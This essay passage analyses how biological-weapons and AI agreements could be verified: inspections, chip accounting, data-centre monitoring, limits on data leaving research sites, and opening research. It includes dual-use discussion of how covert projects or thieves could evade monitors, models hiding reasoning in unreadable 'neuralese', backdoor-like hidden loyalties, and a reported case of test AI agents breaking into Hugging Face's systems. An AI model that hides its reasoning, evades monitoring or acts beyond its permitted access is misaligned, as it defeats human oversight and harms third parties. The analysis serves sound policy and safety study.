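In September 1992 the three governments agreed to let one another visit any non-military biological site at any time, with military sites to follow. American and British teams went to three more Russian sites in 1993 and 1994. At a veterinary institute in Pokrov they saw reinforced bunkers, which a maker of animal vaccines has little obvious need for. Russian teams visited drug company sites in both countries. One was in Indiana, where the US Army had built a germ weapons plant during the Second World War and Pfizer had later made antibiotics.

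The visits stopped because the governments could not agree on rules for military laboratories. Russia insisted on equal access to military sites abroad. The Americans and British thought the visits were meant to check whether Russia had really ended the programme Yeltsin had admitted to, and believed they had no equivalent programme of their own. American drug companies also disliked having Russian officials in their plants. The talks faded out around 1996, and Western inspectors never entered the main Russian military laboratories.

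Kazakhstan, which had no Soviet secrets of its own to protect, was more helpful. In 1995 it let American officials into the former anthrax plant at Stepnogorsk, where they found fermentation tanks several storeys high. It later accepted American money to dismantle the plant.

The American government still says that Russia has an offensive programme, which Russia denies. In 2024 the *Washington Post* published satellite images of about ten new buildings at Sergiyev Posad, one of the military sites that Western inspectors had never entered. Some looked like laboratories for very dangerous germs. Russia could need such laboratories for defence, so better pictures would not show whether the programme is offensive.

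### Why the 2001 protocol failed

In 1994 the convention's members began negotiating a protocol that would add declarations and visits. The chairman's compromise text of 2001 would have required countries to declare their biodefence programmes and certain other laboratories and vaccine plants. Inspectors could have made about 120 visits a year worldwide. On a routine visit, up to four inspectors could have spent two days at a site, after giving two weeks' notice. They could have investigated a suspected laboratory only if a majority of an executive council voted for it, whereas a challenge inspection for chemical weapons goes ahead unless three quarters vote against it.

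The United States rejected the protocol text in July 2001. Dando and Whitby (2024), in *The Chemical Weapons Convention as a Model for WMD Elimination*, quote the US negotiator, Donald Mahley, who said the traditional approach was "not a workable structure for biological weapons". He argued that the protocol would not help verify compliance, would do little to deter violators, and would put national security and business secrets at risk.

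Mahley was probably right that short visits with long notice would have caught few violators. A violator could also have cited a clean visit as proof of innocence. The argument that inspections endanger trade secrets is also stronger in biology than in chemistry. A swab from a drug company's fermentation tank may contain living cells of a strain that took the company years to develop, and a competitor who obtained the swab could grow more of them.

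Dando and Whitby, who worked on a project advising the negotiators, reply that the protocol was meant to build confidence by gathering information about the most relevant sites over many years, and never to verify compliance in the strict sense. This reasonably answers the complaint that one visit proves little, but it doesn't help much with a laboratory that a government leaves off its declaration.

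The protocol's failure in 2001 is weak evidence that no protocol could work. In 2010 Mahley wrote that senior American leaders had never made the protocol a priority. Government agencies found faults in other countries' proposals but did not develop alternatives. Dando and Whitby add that some countries that had seemed to be stalling later became keen advocates of verification.

### Trial visits

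Several governments tested biological inspections at their own sites in the 1990s. Britain ran practice inspections at pharmaceutical and vaccine plants and reported that managed access could protect most commercial secrets. The inspectors learned most from reading documents and talking to staff.

A later trial took place in Georgia after Russia accused the Lugar Center, an American-funded laboratory in Tbilisi, of developing weapons. In November 2018 Georgia invited foreign experts to visit the laboratory, and 22 from 17 countries came. They found nothing inconsistent with peaceful work. Russia declined its invitation and repeated the accusation, so the visit reassured mainly people who were already willing to believe Georgia.

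These trials give a fair idea of what an inspection costs and how much it disrupts a laboratory, but they can't show how often inspectors would catch a cheat, because the hosts volunteered and wanted to look honest. Iraq is still the main test against a determined cheat, and there import records exposed the programme after years of visits had failed to.

### The talks in 2026

Verification returned to the agenda in 2022, when the United States said it was willing to explore possible measures and the convention's members set up a working group. The group can act only by consensus. Guthrie, a longtime independent observer of the convention's meetings, reported that it met in December 2025 without adopting a final report. The group continued into 2026.

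CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) reports that delegates had agreed, formally or informally, on 93.5% of the text by the end of the group's August 2026 session. That figure overstates how close the group is to success, because no paragraph binds anyone until delegates accept the whole report. The chairman had set aside the hardest subjects, including trade sanctions and the extent to which the new bodies should need consensus. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) notes that controls on exports of biological materials and technology also remained in dispute.

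Delegates settled most of what a future group would discuss on verification, using the convention's categories of forbidden activities, agents and equipment. According to a machine-generated United Nations transcript, the Dutch diplomat who led this part of the talks said the text was written to avoid giving experts too much direction about what to discuss. The United States had questioned references to "legally-binding" measures earlier that week, and Iran and Russia had raised objections in several recent sessions.

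The last session is due to run from 7 to 11 December 2026. If it succeeds, the result would probably be another working group to develop verification measures, including on-site ones. Under the 2025 draft, that group would report to the review conference after next, expected in 2032, unless members called a special conference sooner. The Italian diplomat who chaired the 2022 conference warned that if the December session fails, "the whole process risks imploding".

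In *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons*, Lewis (2026) calls proposals for an international agreement on AI and biological weapons "disconnected from reality". The Geneva talks lend his view some support. Diplomats there have spent four years deciding whether to continue discussions on verifying the much older ban on biological weapons.

### What universal access could still do

A universal right of entry would let inspectors into any laboratory, but they would learn more by comparing its records with its stated purpose. A vaccine plant, for example, should be selling vaccine or trying to. Its purchases should match its output, its budget should cover its staff, and its scientists should publish or be able to explain why they don't. The Soviet institutes at Obolensk and Koltsovo employed thousands of people, probably more than their published research and products could account for.

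Suppose 10,000 laboratories have suitable equipment and ten of them hide weapons work. Inspectors compare the laboratories' records on staff, publications, purchases and budgets. Each of these four kinds of record looks suspicious at 60% of the guilty laboratories and 10% of the innocent ones. Visiting every laboratory with suspicious purchase records would take about 1,005 visits and reach six of the ten violators. Visiting only those with at least three kinds of suspicious records would take about 42 visits and reach about five.

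This assumes that the four signs are independent, but a careful violator would falsify all its records together, and an innocent laboratory with bad bookkeeping might fail every test. Inspectors would still have to recognise the weapons work when they arrived. However, an organisation keeping four sets of false records consistent for years needs more accomplices, any of whom might talk.

A programme of 20 scientists inside a real drug company would be much harder to find this way. Its purchases would blend in with the company's ordinary orders, and its lack of publications would look like normal commercial secrecy.

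Inspectors could also investigate suspicious outbreaks. The UN Secretary-General can already send experts to look into alleged use of chemical or biological weapons, but they need the host country's consent to enter. Russia and 17 other countries asked him in October 2026 to review how this works, according to the Russian state media report *Russia, 17 Countries Urge UN Chief to Update Chemical Weapons Probe Mechanism* (Sputnik, 2026).

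The search for the origin of COVID-19 shows how much depends on that consent. American intelligence agencies agreed that the virus was not developed as a weapon, but disagreed about whether it came from an animal or a laboratory accident. In June 2025 the World Health Organization's advisers said they still could not rule out an accident because China had not shared early genetic data or information about its laboratories. A right of entry would have helped most in the first weeks, before samples and records disappeared.

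Open investigation can clear a government too. In 1981 the United States accused the Soviet Union and its allies of spraying toxins over villages in South-East Asia, partly because of yellow spots on leaves. Meselson and others examined the spots and found they were full of pollen and looked like bee droppings. The American government never withdrew the charge, but few scientists now accept it.

### When findings are dangerous

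Inspectors who find a germ weapon may learn how to make one. Such knowledge is an information hazard, meaning true information that can enable harm if it spreads. The problem also affects open science, where researchers normally take the freedom to publish for granted.

In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in the United States, reported that they had altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. More than half of the people known to have caught H5N1 had died of it. In December an American advisory board recommended publishing the conclusions without the details that would let others repeat the work. The board had never before asked journals to hold back results in this way.

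Supporters of full publication argued that health officials needed the details to recognise dangerous changes in wild viruses, and that many scientists had already seen the details. There was also no system for sending this information only to the laboratories that needed it. After the authors revised their papers, the board unanimously supported publishing Kawaoka's and voted 12 to 6 for Fouchier's, and journals printed both in 2012. The Dutch government made Fouchier apply for an export licence before publication, which a universal freedom to publish would presumably have forbidden.

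Both sides had a point, but a journal can later print a method it wrongly withheld, while it cannot recall one it wrongly published. Better tools may also make published details more useful to people with less training. Samuel King and colleagues used AI to design 16 working virus genomes, according to a summary in Homeland Security News Wire's *Our Picks*. Those viruses infect only bacteria, but a commentary in the same journal warned that the rules to govern such work did not yet exist.

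Graded disclosure, which gives different readers different amounts of detail, has improved since 2012. In 2013 Californian researchers described what seemed to be a new botulinum toxin but withheld its genetic sequence because they feared there was no antidote. Scientists released the sequence after tests showed that an existing antitoxin worked against it. In 2025 a team led by Microsoft researchers showed in *Science* that AI could redesign known toxins so that the checks DNA suppliers run on orders might miss them. Before publishing, the team helped suppliers improve their checks. It then gave the most sensitive data to an independent body that vets anyone who asks for it.

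Governments can avoid some decisions about whether to publish risky biological research by preventing the experiments. According to Homeland Security News Wire, under a new American policy officials are to consider the possible consequences of such research before the government pays for it, instead of relying on a short list of pathogens.

An agreement on biological weapons should therefore not require inspectors to publish everything they find. It could still require them to publish the location of a violation, the names of the officials responsible, the money and purchases involved, and the evidence that the purpose was forbidden. The convincing evidence in past cases has seldom included instructions for making a weapon. It consisted of a map, the wind direction and autopsies at Sverdlovsk, and mostly of shipping records in Iraq.

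The genetic sequences, production methods and weapon designs could go to a panel of scientists from several countries, including rivals of the accused. Governments would try to abuse this exception to open publication. In 1979, for example, Soviet officials could have claimed that the details of the anthrax outbreak were too dangerous to release. The panel would therefore have to announce what kind of information it was withholding and why, and set a date to reconsider. It should never have the power to hide that a violation had taken place.

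Even a well-run exception to open publication makes secret programmes harder to detect, because missing publications are weaker evidence of one when honest scientists also withhold some results.

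## Artificial intelligence: inspecting computing power

A trained AI model is a file of numbers that can fit on a pocket-sized drive, so inspectors would have little chance of finding a hidden copy. But training one of the most capable models takes many thousands of specialised chips working together, often for months. Most proposals for verifying an AI agreement therefore start with compute, the processing power used to train and run models.

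### Why inspectors would start with chips

Few companies can make the most advanced AI chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures about 90% of them, according to *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief by the United Nations' scientific advisers. TSMC buys its most precise chip-making machines from a single Dutch company. A government that wanted a secret supply of chips would have to reproduce much of this industry, which China has struggled to do even openly.

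Large numbers of chips are also hard to hide once they are running. Researchers often measure computing power in H100s, an AI chip that Nvidia introduced in 2022. An H100 draws about 700 watts, or roughly twice that including its share of the power for servers and cooling. Ten thousand of them would need about 14 megawatts, the same as 11,000 American homes. The largest AI data centres draw hundreds of megawatts, and satellites can photograph their cooling equipment and power lines.

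### Where the comparison with uranium fails

Chips resemble enriched uranium in that few organisations can produce them and a dangerous project needs a lot of them. But a chip looks the same whether it was used to forecast the weather or to train a forbidden model. Nuclear inspectors can wipe a pipe and find particles from work that ended years ago, whereas inspectors of computing power have to watch the work as it happens or rely on records that nobody has altered.

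Models are also easy to copy, unlike plutonium. A country that steals a model's weights can run as many copies as its chips allow, without doing the training that inspectors are watching for. An agreement therefore has to protect finished models too.

The amount of uranium in a bomb has changed little in decades, but the computing power needed to reach a given level of AI ability keeps falling as researchers find better methods. If a dangerous model needs 10,000 chips today and the requirement halves every year, a violator would need about 310 chips after five years and 16 after a little more than nine. Scott Alexander's *Introducing Plan A*, published on his blog Astral Codex Ten, concedes that agreements between countries that don't trust each other become impossible once ordinary university hardware can train a dangerous AI.

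Hidden chips break down and fall behind newer ones, unlike stolen plutonium, which remains usable for thousands of years. This helps inspectors, but less so if the agreement also stops companies from making better chips.

### From the factory to the data centre

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) measures training by the number of arithmetic operations used, or FLOP. It would ban any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Smaller runs would be unrestricted. The ban would be strict even by the standards of 2025, when training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 had already taken about four times the upper limit.

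The treaty would also forbid anyone from keeping more than the equivalent of 16 H100s outside a monitored site. That many chips cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, a realistic rate for training, 16 of them would take 18 days to reach the lower limit and about five years to reach the upper one. A thousand chips would reach the upper limit in a month.

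Inspectors could not search the world for every group of 17 chips, because such a group would fit in a single cabinet. But the low limit makes any larger collection a violation, whatever its owner says it is for. The exemption for private homes would do little to weaken inspection, since even 16 of these chips would strain an ordinary house's electricity supply.

Verification would start with recording what chip factories make and where they send it. This is fairly easy for new chips because there are few factories. For chips already in use, Scher and colleagues would combine sales records and compulsory reporting with electricity data, intelligence work, whistleblowers and challenge inspections.

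Owners would then register their chips, and inspectors would compare the register with the factories' records. As with nuclear material, they would have to explain any difference:

missing chips = chips made − chips registered − chips scrapped

If factories had made the equivalent of 10 million H100s and owners could account for 98.5% of them, 150,000 would be missing. At the same rate as before, those chips could perform 10²⁴ operations in less than five hours. Many might have broken, so owners would have to keep broken chips until inspectors had counted them.

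The next step is to confirm that registered chips stay where they should. One way to do this would be to have each chip answer coded messages from a computer at a known location. Signals cannot travel faster than light, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds must be less than 1,500 kilometres away. This would show that a chip had left the country, but not that it had moved across town. The method also fails if someone extracts the chip's secret key and uses it to answer from another device.

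Tracking chips is more promising than looking for secret data centres, because a violator might spread the work over many ordinary buildings. A universal right of entry would help most when chip records pointed to one of those buildings. Without such a lead, inspectors would have to choose buildings at random and would have almost no chance of finding a violation.

### Checking what the chips are doing

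At a monitored data centre, inspectors would first want to know whether the chips were training a new model or running an existing one (inference). Scher and colleagues propose initially giving inspectors continuous physical access to the chips. They hope that tamper-resistant features inside the chips will eventually allow fewer inspections and more freedom to use AI.

One possible check limits how much data groups of chips can exchange. A model with a trillion weights takes up about a terabyte if each weight needs one byte. Sending one complete update of the model over a link limited to 10 megabytes a second would take about 28 hours, whereas ordinary training may exchange updates every few seconds. Answers to users are mostly short text, so the limit would barely affect them, though it would interfere more with video. Researchers are already developing training methods that exchange less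 data, so the limit might slow a violator less than these figures suggest.

Inspectors could also check a sample of the data centre's past work. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) describes a design in which devices on every cable into and out of the data centre compute hashes of the traffic. A hash is a short digital fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the data. An auditor could later select a piece of traffic at random, and the owner would have to send the original data to a secure building. Computers there would check the data against the fingerprint and could repeat the calculation to see whether the declared model produced the result.

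If auditors rechecked one record in a thousand, someone who falsified 100 records would have a 90% chance of escaping detection. The chance would fall to 37% with 1,000 false records and to less than 1% with 5,000. A small sample could therefore expose a large secret training run if hiding the run required falsifying many records. Sampling would not detect traffic on an untapped cable.

Even the technical proposals need people on the site. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes a system that engineers could add to existing data centres using ordinary parts, without letting confidential data leave the site. But guards and inspectors would first have to make sure that every device was connected correctly, and the system's builders would have to block hidden signals in the permitted traffic.

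The system would also produce false alarms. If it covered 500 data centres and each had one unexplained mismatch a month, inspectors would have to investigate 6,000 mismatches a year. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a forum version of the same proposal, warns that an agreement would quickly collapse if governments treated every technical fault as cheating. It recommends testing the system for common faults and agreeing in advance on how much more the owner must disclose at each stage of an investigation.

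Publishing some of the evidence would be easier to accept here than in a weapons laboratory. An agreement could make public the number of chips at each site and the fingerprints, which reveal almost nothing about the original data. Independent analysts could then notice if an owner later replaced a record. But they could not repeat the calculations without the model's weights and users' private messages, so they would still have to trust the inspectors on the most important question, whether the records are accurate.

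### What is ready and what is not

Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification for projects that use thousands of chips for several months. Inspectors would have to confirm that the declared work followed the rules and that no undeclared work was taking place in known or hidden data centres. Each layer could in principle be enough by itself to confirm both.

| Layer | How it would work | Readiness and main weakness |
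|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | The chip keeps a record of its own work | Some features are already common, but verification needs stronger ones and perhaps new chips |
| Network taps | Devices copy the data that chips exchange | Engineers could add some versions to existing chips, but the analysis still needs research |
| Power meters and other sensors | Inspectors compare physical measurements with the declared work | Needs new sensors, secure computers for the analysis and better tests for faked work |
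| Whistleblower programmes | Employees report violations | Ready to start, but effectiveness unclear |
| Interviews | Inspectors question employees | Simple and familiar, but effectiveness unclear |
| National intelligence | Governments spy on one another's projects | Already in use, but other countries cannot easily check the findings |

Baker and colleagues expect that violators could probably get around the first three layers until researchers make substantial progress, and they give no date for that progress. Their working paper had not been formally peer reviewed, and it draws on a literature review and 18 expert interviews rather than tests of a complete system.

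If the six layers failed independently and each missed half of all violations, only one violation in 64 would escape all six, compared with one in eight for the three human layers alone. But fear of the government would probably weaken all three human layers at once. The technical layers would therefore be most useful in countries where people fear the government, which are also the countries where installing them would be hardest.

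Scher and Thiergart, in their catalogue of verification mechanisms, are more hopeful about starting soon. They accept that many of the best technical solutions don't exist yet but argue that greater access, such as inspections of data centres, can often take their place. This is reasonable for known sites, where inspectors could count chips, check cables and switch off equipment. But governments would have to let foreign inspectors in among their most valuable computers, and the technical solutions are meant to avoid that exposure.

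Work on the missing technology has begun, but on a small scale. Amodo, a British hardware firm that sells its expertise in this field, reports in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* that it is building a pilot system on a rack of Nvidia chips to repeat and check their calculations. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* estimates that a demonstration device would cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. IFP, an American think tank, still lists hardware for testing and a fully verifiable data centre among its recommendations. In Cankaya's *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*, one of the field's own engineers describes it as "tiny and bottlenecked by talent and funding".

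### How much a covert project could hide

The AI Futures Project has published the most detailed estimates of what a cheat might get away with. In July 2026 it released Plan A, a scenario in which the United States and China jointly control the supply of AI chips and delay AI much smarter than humans from 2030 to 2040. *AI 2040*, the post that launched the scenario, calls it a recommendation, not a prediction. Plan A also requires companies to make their research public, a proposal separate from its controls on chips.

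Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the scenario, reports the group's estimate that the two countries could track down 98.5% of existing chips. They would move these to licensed data centres that both sides could audit. He says the monitoring technology would take one or two years to prepare. A podcast summary by Rodriguez and Cox puts the cost of the initial hardware at less than $10 billion and says monitoring would add perhaps 0.1–1% to the cost of each new data centre.

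The forecasters also estimated how many chips China could hide if it started a year before the agreement. They are 80% confident that a competent effort could secure 0.1% to 1.4% of the world's AI computing power without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. Their middle estimate is equivalent to about 1.5 million H100s. A reader quotes their answer in the discussion below the AI Futures Project's *Plan A*, a list of open research questions.

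That is a small share of a very large total. At the rate used earlier, 1.5 million H100s would pass MIRI's upper limit in about half an hour. They would draw about two gigawatts, the output of two large nuclear reactors. Newer chips would need less electricity for the same work, but the project would still have to spread them over many sites or disguise a very large power supply.

The AI Futures Project expects a covert project to fail mainly because its rivals would have so much more computing power. It estimates that a tenfold cut in computing power would make an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve AI research, about six times slower, with an 80% range of 3.5 to 8. If the same relationship holds for larger cuts, a covert project with one thirtieth of the computing power it would need to finish in a year would take about 14 years. The 80% range would then be 6 to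 22 years, and the lower end is well within the life of the agreement.

The group estimates that a covert project in its scenario would have less than a 10% chance of staying undetected and advancing fast enough to win, according to a passage quoted by a reader on the AI Futures Project's blog. The group concludes that cheating would not be worthwhile. The reader objects that China might gain just from the agreement slowing the United States, even if the covert project failed. This objection seems right but incomplete, because China would also be slowing its own legal projects and risking punishment if caught.

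Nobody can test these estimates yet. The group admits that its members had different intuitions about covert projects and remain very uncertain, particularly about how fast software is improving. A new training method that needed much less computing power would help a covert project more than a few extra chips would. The scenario is therefore designed to slow progress in methods while allowing legal data centres to grow, because ideas, unlike chips, can spread to a covert project.

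The group behind the scenario estimates that the agreement is more likely to fall apart than to lose to a covert project. *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, a critical essay by Friedman, reports that the group sees a 48% chance of collapse or serious impairment within ten years. Better monitoring would reduce disputes about cheating, but it would not persuade a future government to stay if it had changed its mind about the agreement.

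Friedman also points out that the scenario moves from early prototypes to almost complete accounting of the world's chips in about three years. He says the project's own assessment lists core work on inspections, data leaks, reporting and large-scale monitoring as not started or not on track. *Fides*, an open-source prototype of one monitoring device, summarises Amodo's progress report on the 17 pieces of engineering the scheme needs. Four were active, six had not started and seven were not on track. Some of the work has therefore begun, but a government could not rely on the system today. Meeting Alexander's estimate of one or two years would probably require much more money and staff than the field now has.

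### Who would inspect the data centres

Governments would also have to find people who could run such a system. Andersson Sundén and colleagues compare an AI inspectorate with the IAEA and the OPCW, whose inspectors earn about $80,000–130,000 a year. Senior engineers working on the most advanced AI may earn between $500,000 and $3 million. Employing 500 of them at $500,000 each would cost $250 million a year, slightly more than the IAEA and the OPCW together spend on verification.

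The cost is small compared with that of a large data centre. An inspectorate would not need a leading researcher for every job, since electricians could check cables and accountants could trace chip sales. Keeping the experts it did need would be harder. The OPCW already loses experience because it limits most staff to seven years, and Andersson Sundén and colleagues think an AI inspectorate should avoid such a rule.

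Rules for AI would also become outdated faster than those for chemical weapons. The inspection procedures in the Chemical Weapons Convention have largely remained in place since 1997, while Andersson Sundén and colleagues expect AI capabilities to change every 6 to 24 months. An AI agreement would need a way to update its technical rules without ratifying them again. Scher and colleagues propose letting the parties change the training limits after the agreement takes effect and keeping the governing council small, beginning with the United States and China. A small council would make changes quicker but leave most countries with little say over rules that bind them.

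Andersson Sundén and colleagues recommend creating a new organisation rather than giving the IAEA extra duties. It would draw on the OPCW's experience of working with industry and, like the nuclear test ban with its network of 337 facilities, rely on constant monitoring. The AI network would monitor electricity use, chip exports and patterns in cloud computing. Inspectors would routinely visit the most important data centres, and would visit other sites when the network detected something unusual or a member requested an inspection.

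The most useful proposal is that some anomalies should trigger a challenge inspection automatically. No government would then have to accuse a powerful rival, and the need to do so has been the weak point of the Chemical Weapons Convention. However, governments would still have to agree on what counts as an anomaly. If they set the threshold too low, inspectors would have to visit ordinary new factories that use a lot of electricity. A powerful country could also still refuse to admit inspectors.

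### Weapons that use AI

Counting chips would do little to control autonomous weapons. A drone's ability to choose its own targets comes from software, and a drone that waits for a pilot's order can use the same aircraft, camera and processor. An inspector who took a drone apart might learn that it was capable of autonomy, but not whether its owner would use it that way. Even if she read the program, soldiers could replace it after she left.

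Earlier arms control agreements sometimes solved a similar problem by requiring visible differences between weapons. Under the SALT II treaty of 1979, American and Soviet bombers that carried long-range cruise missiles had to look different from those that did not, in ways connected with their function. A ban on autonomous targeting has no obvious equivalent. Governments could require a radio link to a human operator, but a drone with a radio can still act without the operator, and armies want autonomy partly because enemies jam radio signals.

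The training limits would not help much either. A small model that recognises vehicles in camera images takes far less than 10²² FLOP to train, and it can run on cheap processors like those in civilian devices. Inspectors might have more success with military systems that depend on large models in data centres, such as those that analyse intelligence or plan attacks. They would still have to distinguish that work from ordinary office tasks, and armies would object strongly to the inspections.

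*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, 2025) concludes that detailed regulation of mobile AI devices in sensitive areas such as weapons faces severe political challenges. The AI Futures Project leaves open whether the United States and China should agree to ban or allow the most powerful AI weapons. Under a ban, one of them might gain a decisive advantage by developing the weapons in secret, but allowing them might start another arms race.

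Inspectors could still verify some narrower rules. They could count large drones, check the size of the weapons they carry, or confirm that certain bases held none. Verifying rules about human control might depend more on evidence from actual attacks. The physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann suggested in 2013 that armed forces keep a record of each attack and the human decision behind it, along with a digital fingerprint of the record. Investigators could later ask for the record and use the fingerprint to tell whether someone had altered it.

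This could expose a false account of an attack, but a record that matches its fingerprint may have been false when it was made. An operator who approves a target every few seconds may be barely assessing each one. Witnesses and published video would help investigators check the record, but could seldom show whether a person or a program had chosen the target.

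## Artificial intelligence: opening the research

Counting chips can show inspectors how much AI research a company could do, but not whether the research is safe. In the transparency plan that accompanied Plan A, the AI Futures Project recommends total research transparency, which would make nearly all research on the most capable models public almost immediately so that everyone could judge it for themselves. The models' weights would remain secured. This proposal would require AI companies to disclose their own work, whereas a universal inspection agreement would leave people free to publish what they found.

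The group set three conditions for any such scheme. The American and Chinese governments must each be able to check how the other uses its computing power without relying on trust. Even a powerful state's hackers must be unable to steal the model weights. Ordinary customers must keep access to the best models, because the group thinks people learn much more from using a model than from reading test results.

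### Two kinds of data centre

Inference data centres would run finished models for customers. Anyone could send them requests, but they could return only answers from approved models. Research data centres would host all training runs and experiments, and would need much tighter control because somebody could use them to start an intelligence explosion. Technology companies would still own and run them, on shared campuses. American and Chinese auditors would make sure that every company's machines kept full logs.

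The logs would go into two internal databases. One, the opaque database, would contain the weights, the models' internal calculations, and some of the training data and settings. No human could look inside it, not even the company's own researchers. The other would contain everything else, including code, prompts and the reasoning that AI systems write out as they work, and people on the campus could read it directly.

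A third database would be public. It would record everything that entered or left the campus and what researchers did there, and anyone could ask to have an item from the readable internal database copied into it. Members of the public could also buy computing time on the campus and have the same access as a company researcher. They could run experiments on half-trained models, or ask an AI system to search the internal records and write a report.

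Customers would keep some privacy. AI systems used for everyday work such as medical or legal advice could run without storing conversations, but only if they were somewhat less capable than the best models. Guards would carry some of the other conversations to the research campus for safety researchers to study, so customers who used the best models would have to accept that a stranger might read theirs. Guards would also carry over all the records of AI systems that worked on robots, chips or dangerous germs.

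### How long a stolen model would take to leave

The plan would limit the data leaving a research campus to about 1 megabyte a second. The time a file needs is

time = file size ÷ 1,000,000 bytes per second

Sending the one-terabyte model from the earlier example would take nearly 12 days. A model ten times as large would take almost four months. A thief who could use only 1% of the line's capacity without attracting attention would need more than three years for the smaller model and about 32 years for the larger one.

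Twelve days is short enough that the cap would work only if someone monitored the line. Users would bid for space on it in a continuous auction, and a copy of everything they sent would go into the public database. A thief would have to outbid other users for days and disguise the weights as something innocent. Finished models would also have to travel to the inference data centres over a much faster connection, where they might be easier to steal.

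The cap would not protect ideas. A 100-kilobyte program containing a new training method would leave in a tenth of a second.

### The four options

The AI Futures Project compares total research transparency with three alternatives.

| Option | Who could see the research | New methods that would leak |
|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | Everyone | About 67% |
| Filtered transparency | Researchers and auditors on the campus; the public might get redacted reports | About 47% |
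| Algorithmic security | Researchers and auditors who may not leave the campus or send messages out | About 14% |
| Shutdown | Nobody, because large-scale research would stop | No estimate |

The shutdown resembles the one proposed in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty. It would need much less intrusive inspection because there would be no research to monitor. In the Plan A scenario, it lasts about six months in 2029.

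The percentages are the group's very rough guesses, and its members say they are not security experts. They give no time period, which matters because a method that leaks after five years helps a covert project much less than one that leaks within a week. The figure for total transparency is below 100% because some progress comes from improving large datasets, which would mostly stay closed. Filtered transparency leaks almost half because researchers could memorise a method and take it home.

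Suppose legal research makes training ten times as efficient, and a covert project receives the leaked share of that gain, measured on a logarithmic scale. The project's own training would become 10^0.67, or about 4.7, times as efficient under total transparency, 3.0 times under filtered transparency and 1.4 times under algorithmic security. If governments slowed legal research so that efficiency only doubled, the covert project would gain a factor of about 1.6 even with everything published, which is almost as low as under algorithmic security without the slowdown.

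The group relies on Plan A's limits on new methods as its main defence against leaks, and fears badly made rules more than covert projects.

### Would companies stop racing?

The group argues that AI companies race to find better methods because those methods are their main advantage over competitors. If everyone could copy a method on the day somebody found it, the advantage would disappear. In the earlier model of temptation, a player that gets 4 from mutual restraint and 5 from pulling ahead alone will pull ahead. If instant copying reduced the 5 to 3, the player would prefer restraint.

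Many current AI models write out their reasoning in words, so people can sometimes see when a model is planning something it shouldn't. Researchers could instead build models that reason in strings of numbers nobody can read, called neuralese. Many AI researchers would regret this, but each company has a reason to explore it in case a competitor does. With total transparency, each company could see that the others weren't developing neuralese, and any company that did would have to share the benefits.

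This argument is sound for methods but weaker for everything else that makes a company successful. A company with three times as many chips as its competitors would still get more out of a shared method, and it could also compete through its private datasets. Plan A would need its separate controls on chips to deal with that.

Past openness is also mixed evidence. Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and OpenAI and Anthropic built their businesses on it. A reader of the AI Futures Project's launch post cites this to argue that AI has advanced so fast mainly because researchers give their ideas away. But companies could choose what to publish then, and they published less as the commercial stakes grew. They might invest less in finding new methods if they had to publish them all.

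### Would the public make better rules?

Under the present secrecy, a few officials would have to decide which AI abilities are too dangerous and which methods to ban. The only experts who had seen the latest evidence would work for the companies those officials were trying to regulate. Rival companies could check one another's work, but they might all share a bias against regulation. The AI Futures Project thinks published research would let academics, courts and competitors find mistakes publicly.

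There is a good case for opening AI research because the science is so unsettled. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra 2026) argues that talk of auditing AI companies is premature. There are no agreed methods for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. Companies report good test results, but outsiders can't easily tell whether training merely taught the models to pass the tests. An auditor who certifies compliance with a poor standard adds little, and a better standard is hard to develop if most researchers can't see the evidence.

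Public scrutiny would also make cheating riskier. A company hiding a forbidden training run could try to guess what a small team of auditors would check, but it could not predict what thousands of strangers would look for.

If AI research were opened to the public, people would have far too much to read. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Three outside researchers investigated, spending six days on site in total. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), they had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents. One of the investigators, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. The public would depend on similar tools to search a much larger archive, so the tools' flaws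 would limit how well it could scrutinize the research.

The group may also overstate how well publication would expose a model trained with a hidden agenda, such as a secret loyalty to its maker or to a government. It says total transparency would nearly eliminate this threat because anyone could follow the records of the model's training. But large parts of the training data would stay in a database that no human could read, and somebody could plant the hidden agenda there.

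### The case against publishing algorithms

Publishing a better training method helps everyone who wants to build a dangerous model, including people the agreement is meant to stop. One critic commenting on the AI Futures Project's post fears that researchers will discover a method efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware, which would make controls on large data centres useless. The critic would restrict advanced knowledge to researchers with security clearances, station Chinese officials in American laboratories and American officials in Chinese ones, and punish anyone who spread the methods further. The United States has long restricted publication about military radar and nuclear weapons.

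A member of the group replied that Plan A already includes serious attempts to slow the discovery of new methods. Restricting what researchers may say would probably make the public worse at judging AI risks, and it has the usual drawbacks of restricting speech. He would still consider it if it had enough political support and somebody found a way to limit the harm.

Another commenter objected to the critic's alternative because, if only the US and Chinese governments knew about an extremely efficient method, each could run it in secret and neither could be sure that the other was holding back. The critic replied that the main benefit would be delay, and put the probability of human extinction within three years at 95% even if the two governments kept the method to themselves.

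Much of the dispute therefore depends on whether a breakthrough of this kind is likely without large data centres. A third commenter estimates that about 90% of progress in methods depends on a lot of computing power. If so, controls on chips would also slow the discovery of new methods, and publication would be less dangerous.

The leak estimates understate how useful secrecy would be against small groups. The difference between 67% and 47% is modest partly because a powerful state could send spies or question returning researchers. A criminal gang or small laboratory has no intelligence service, so it would gain much more from open publication than a state would.

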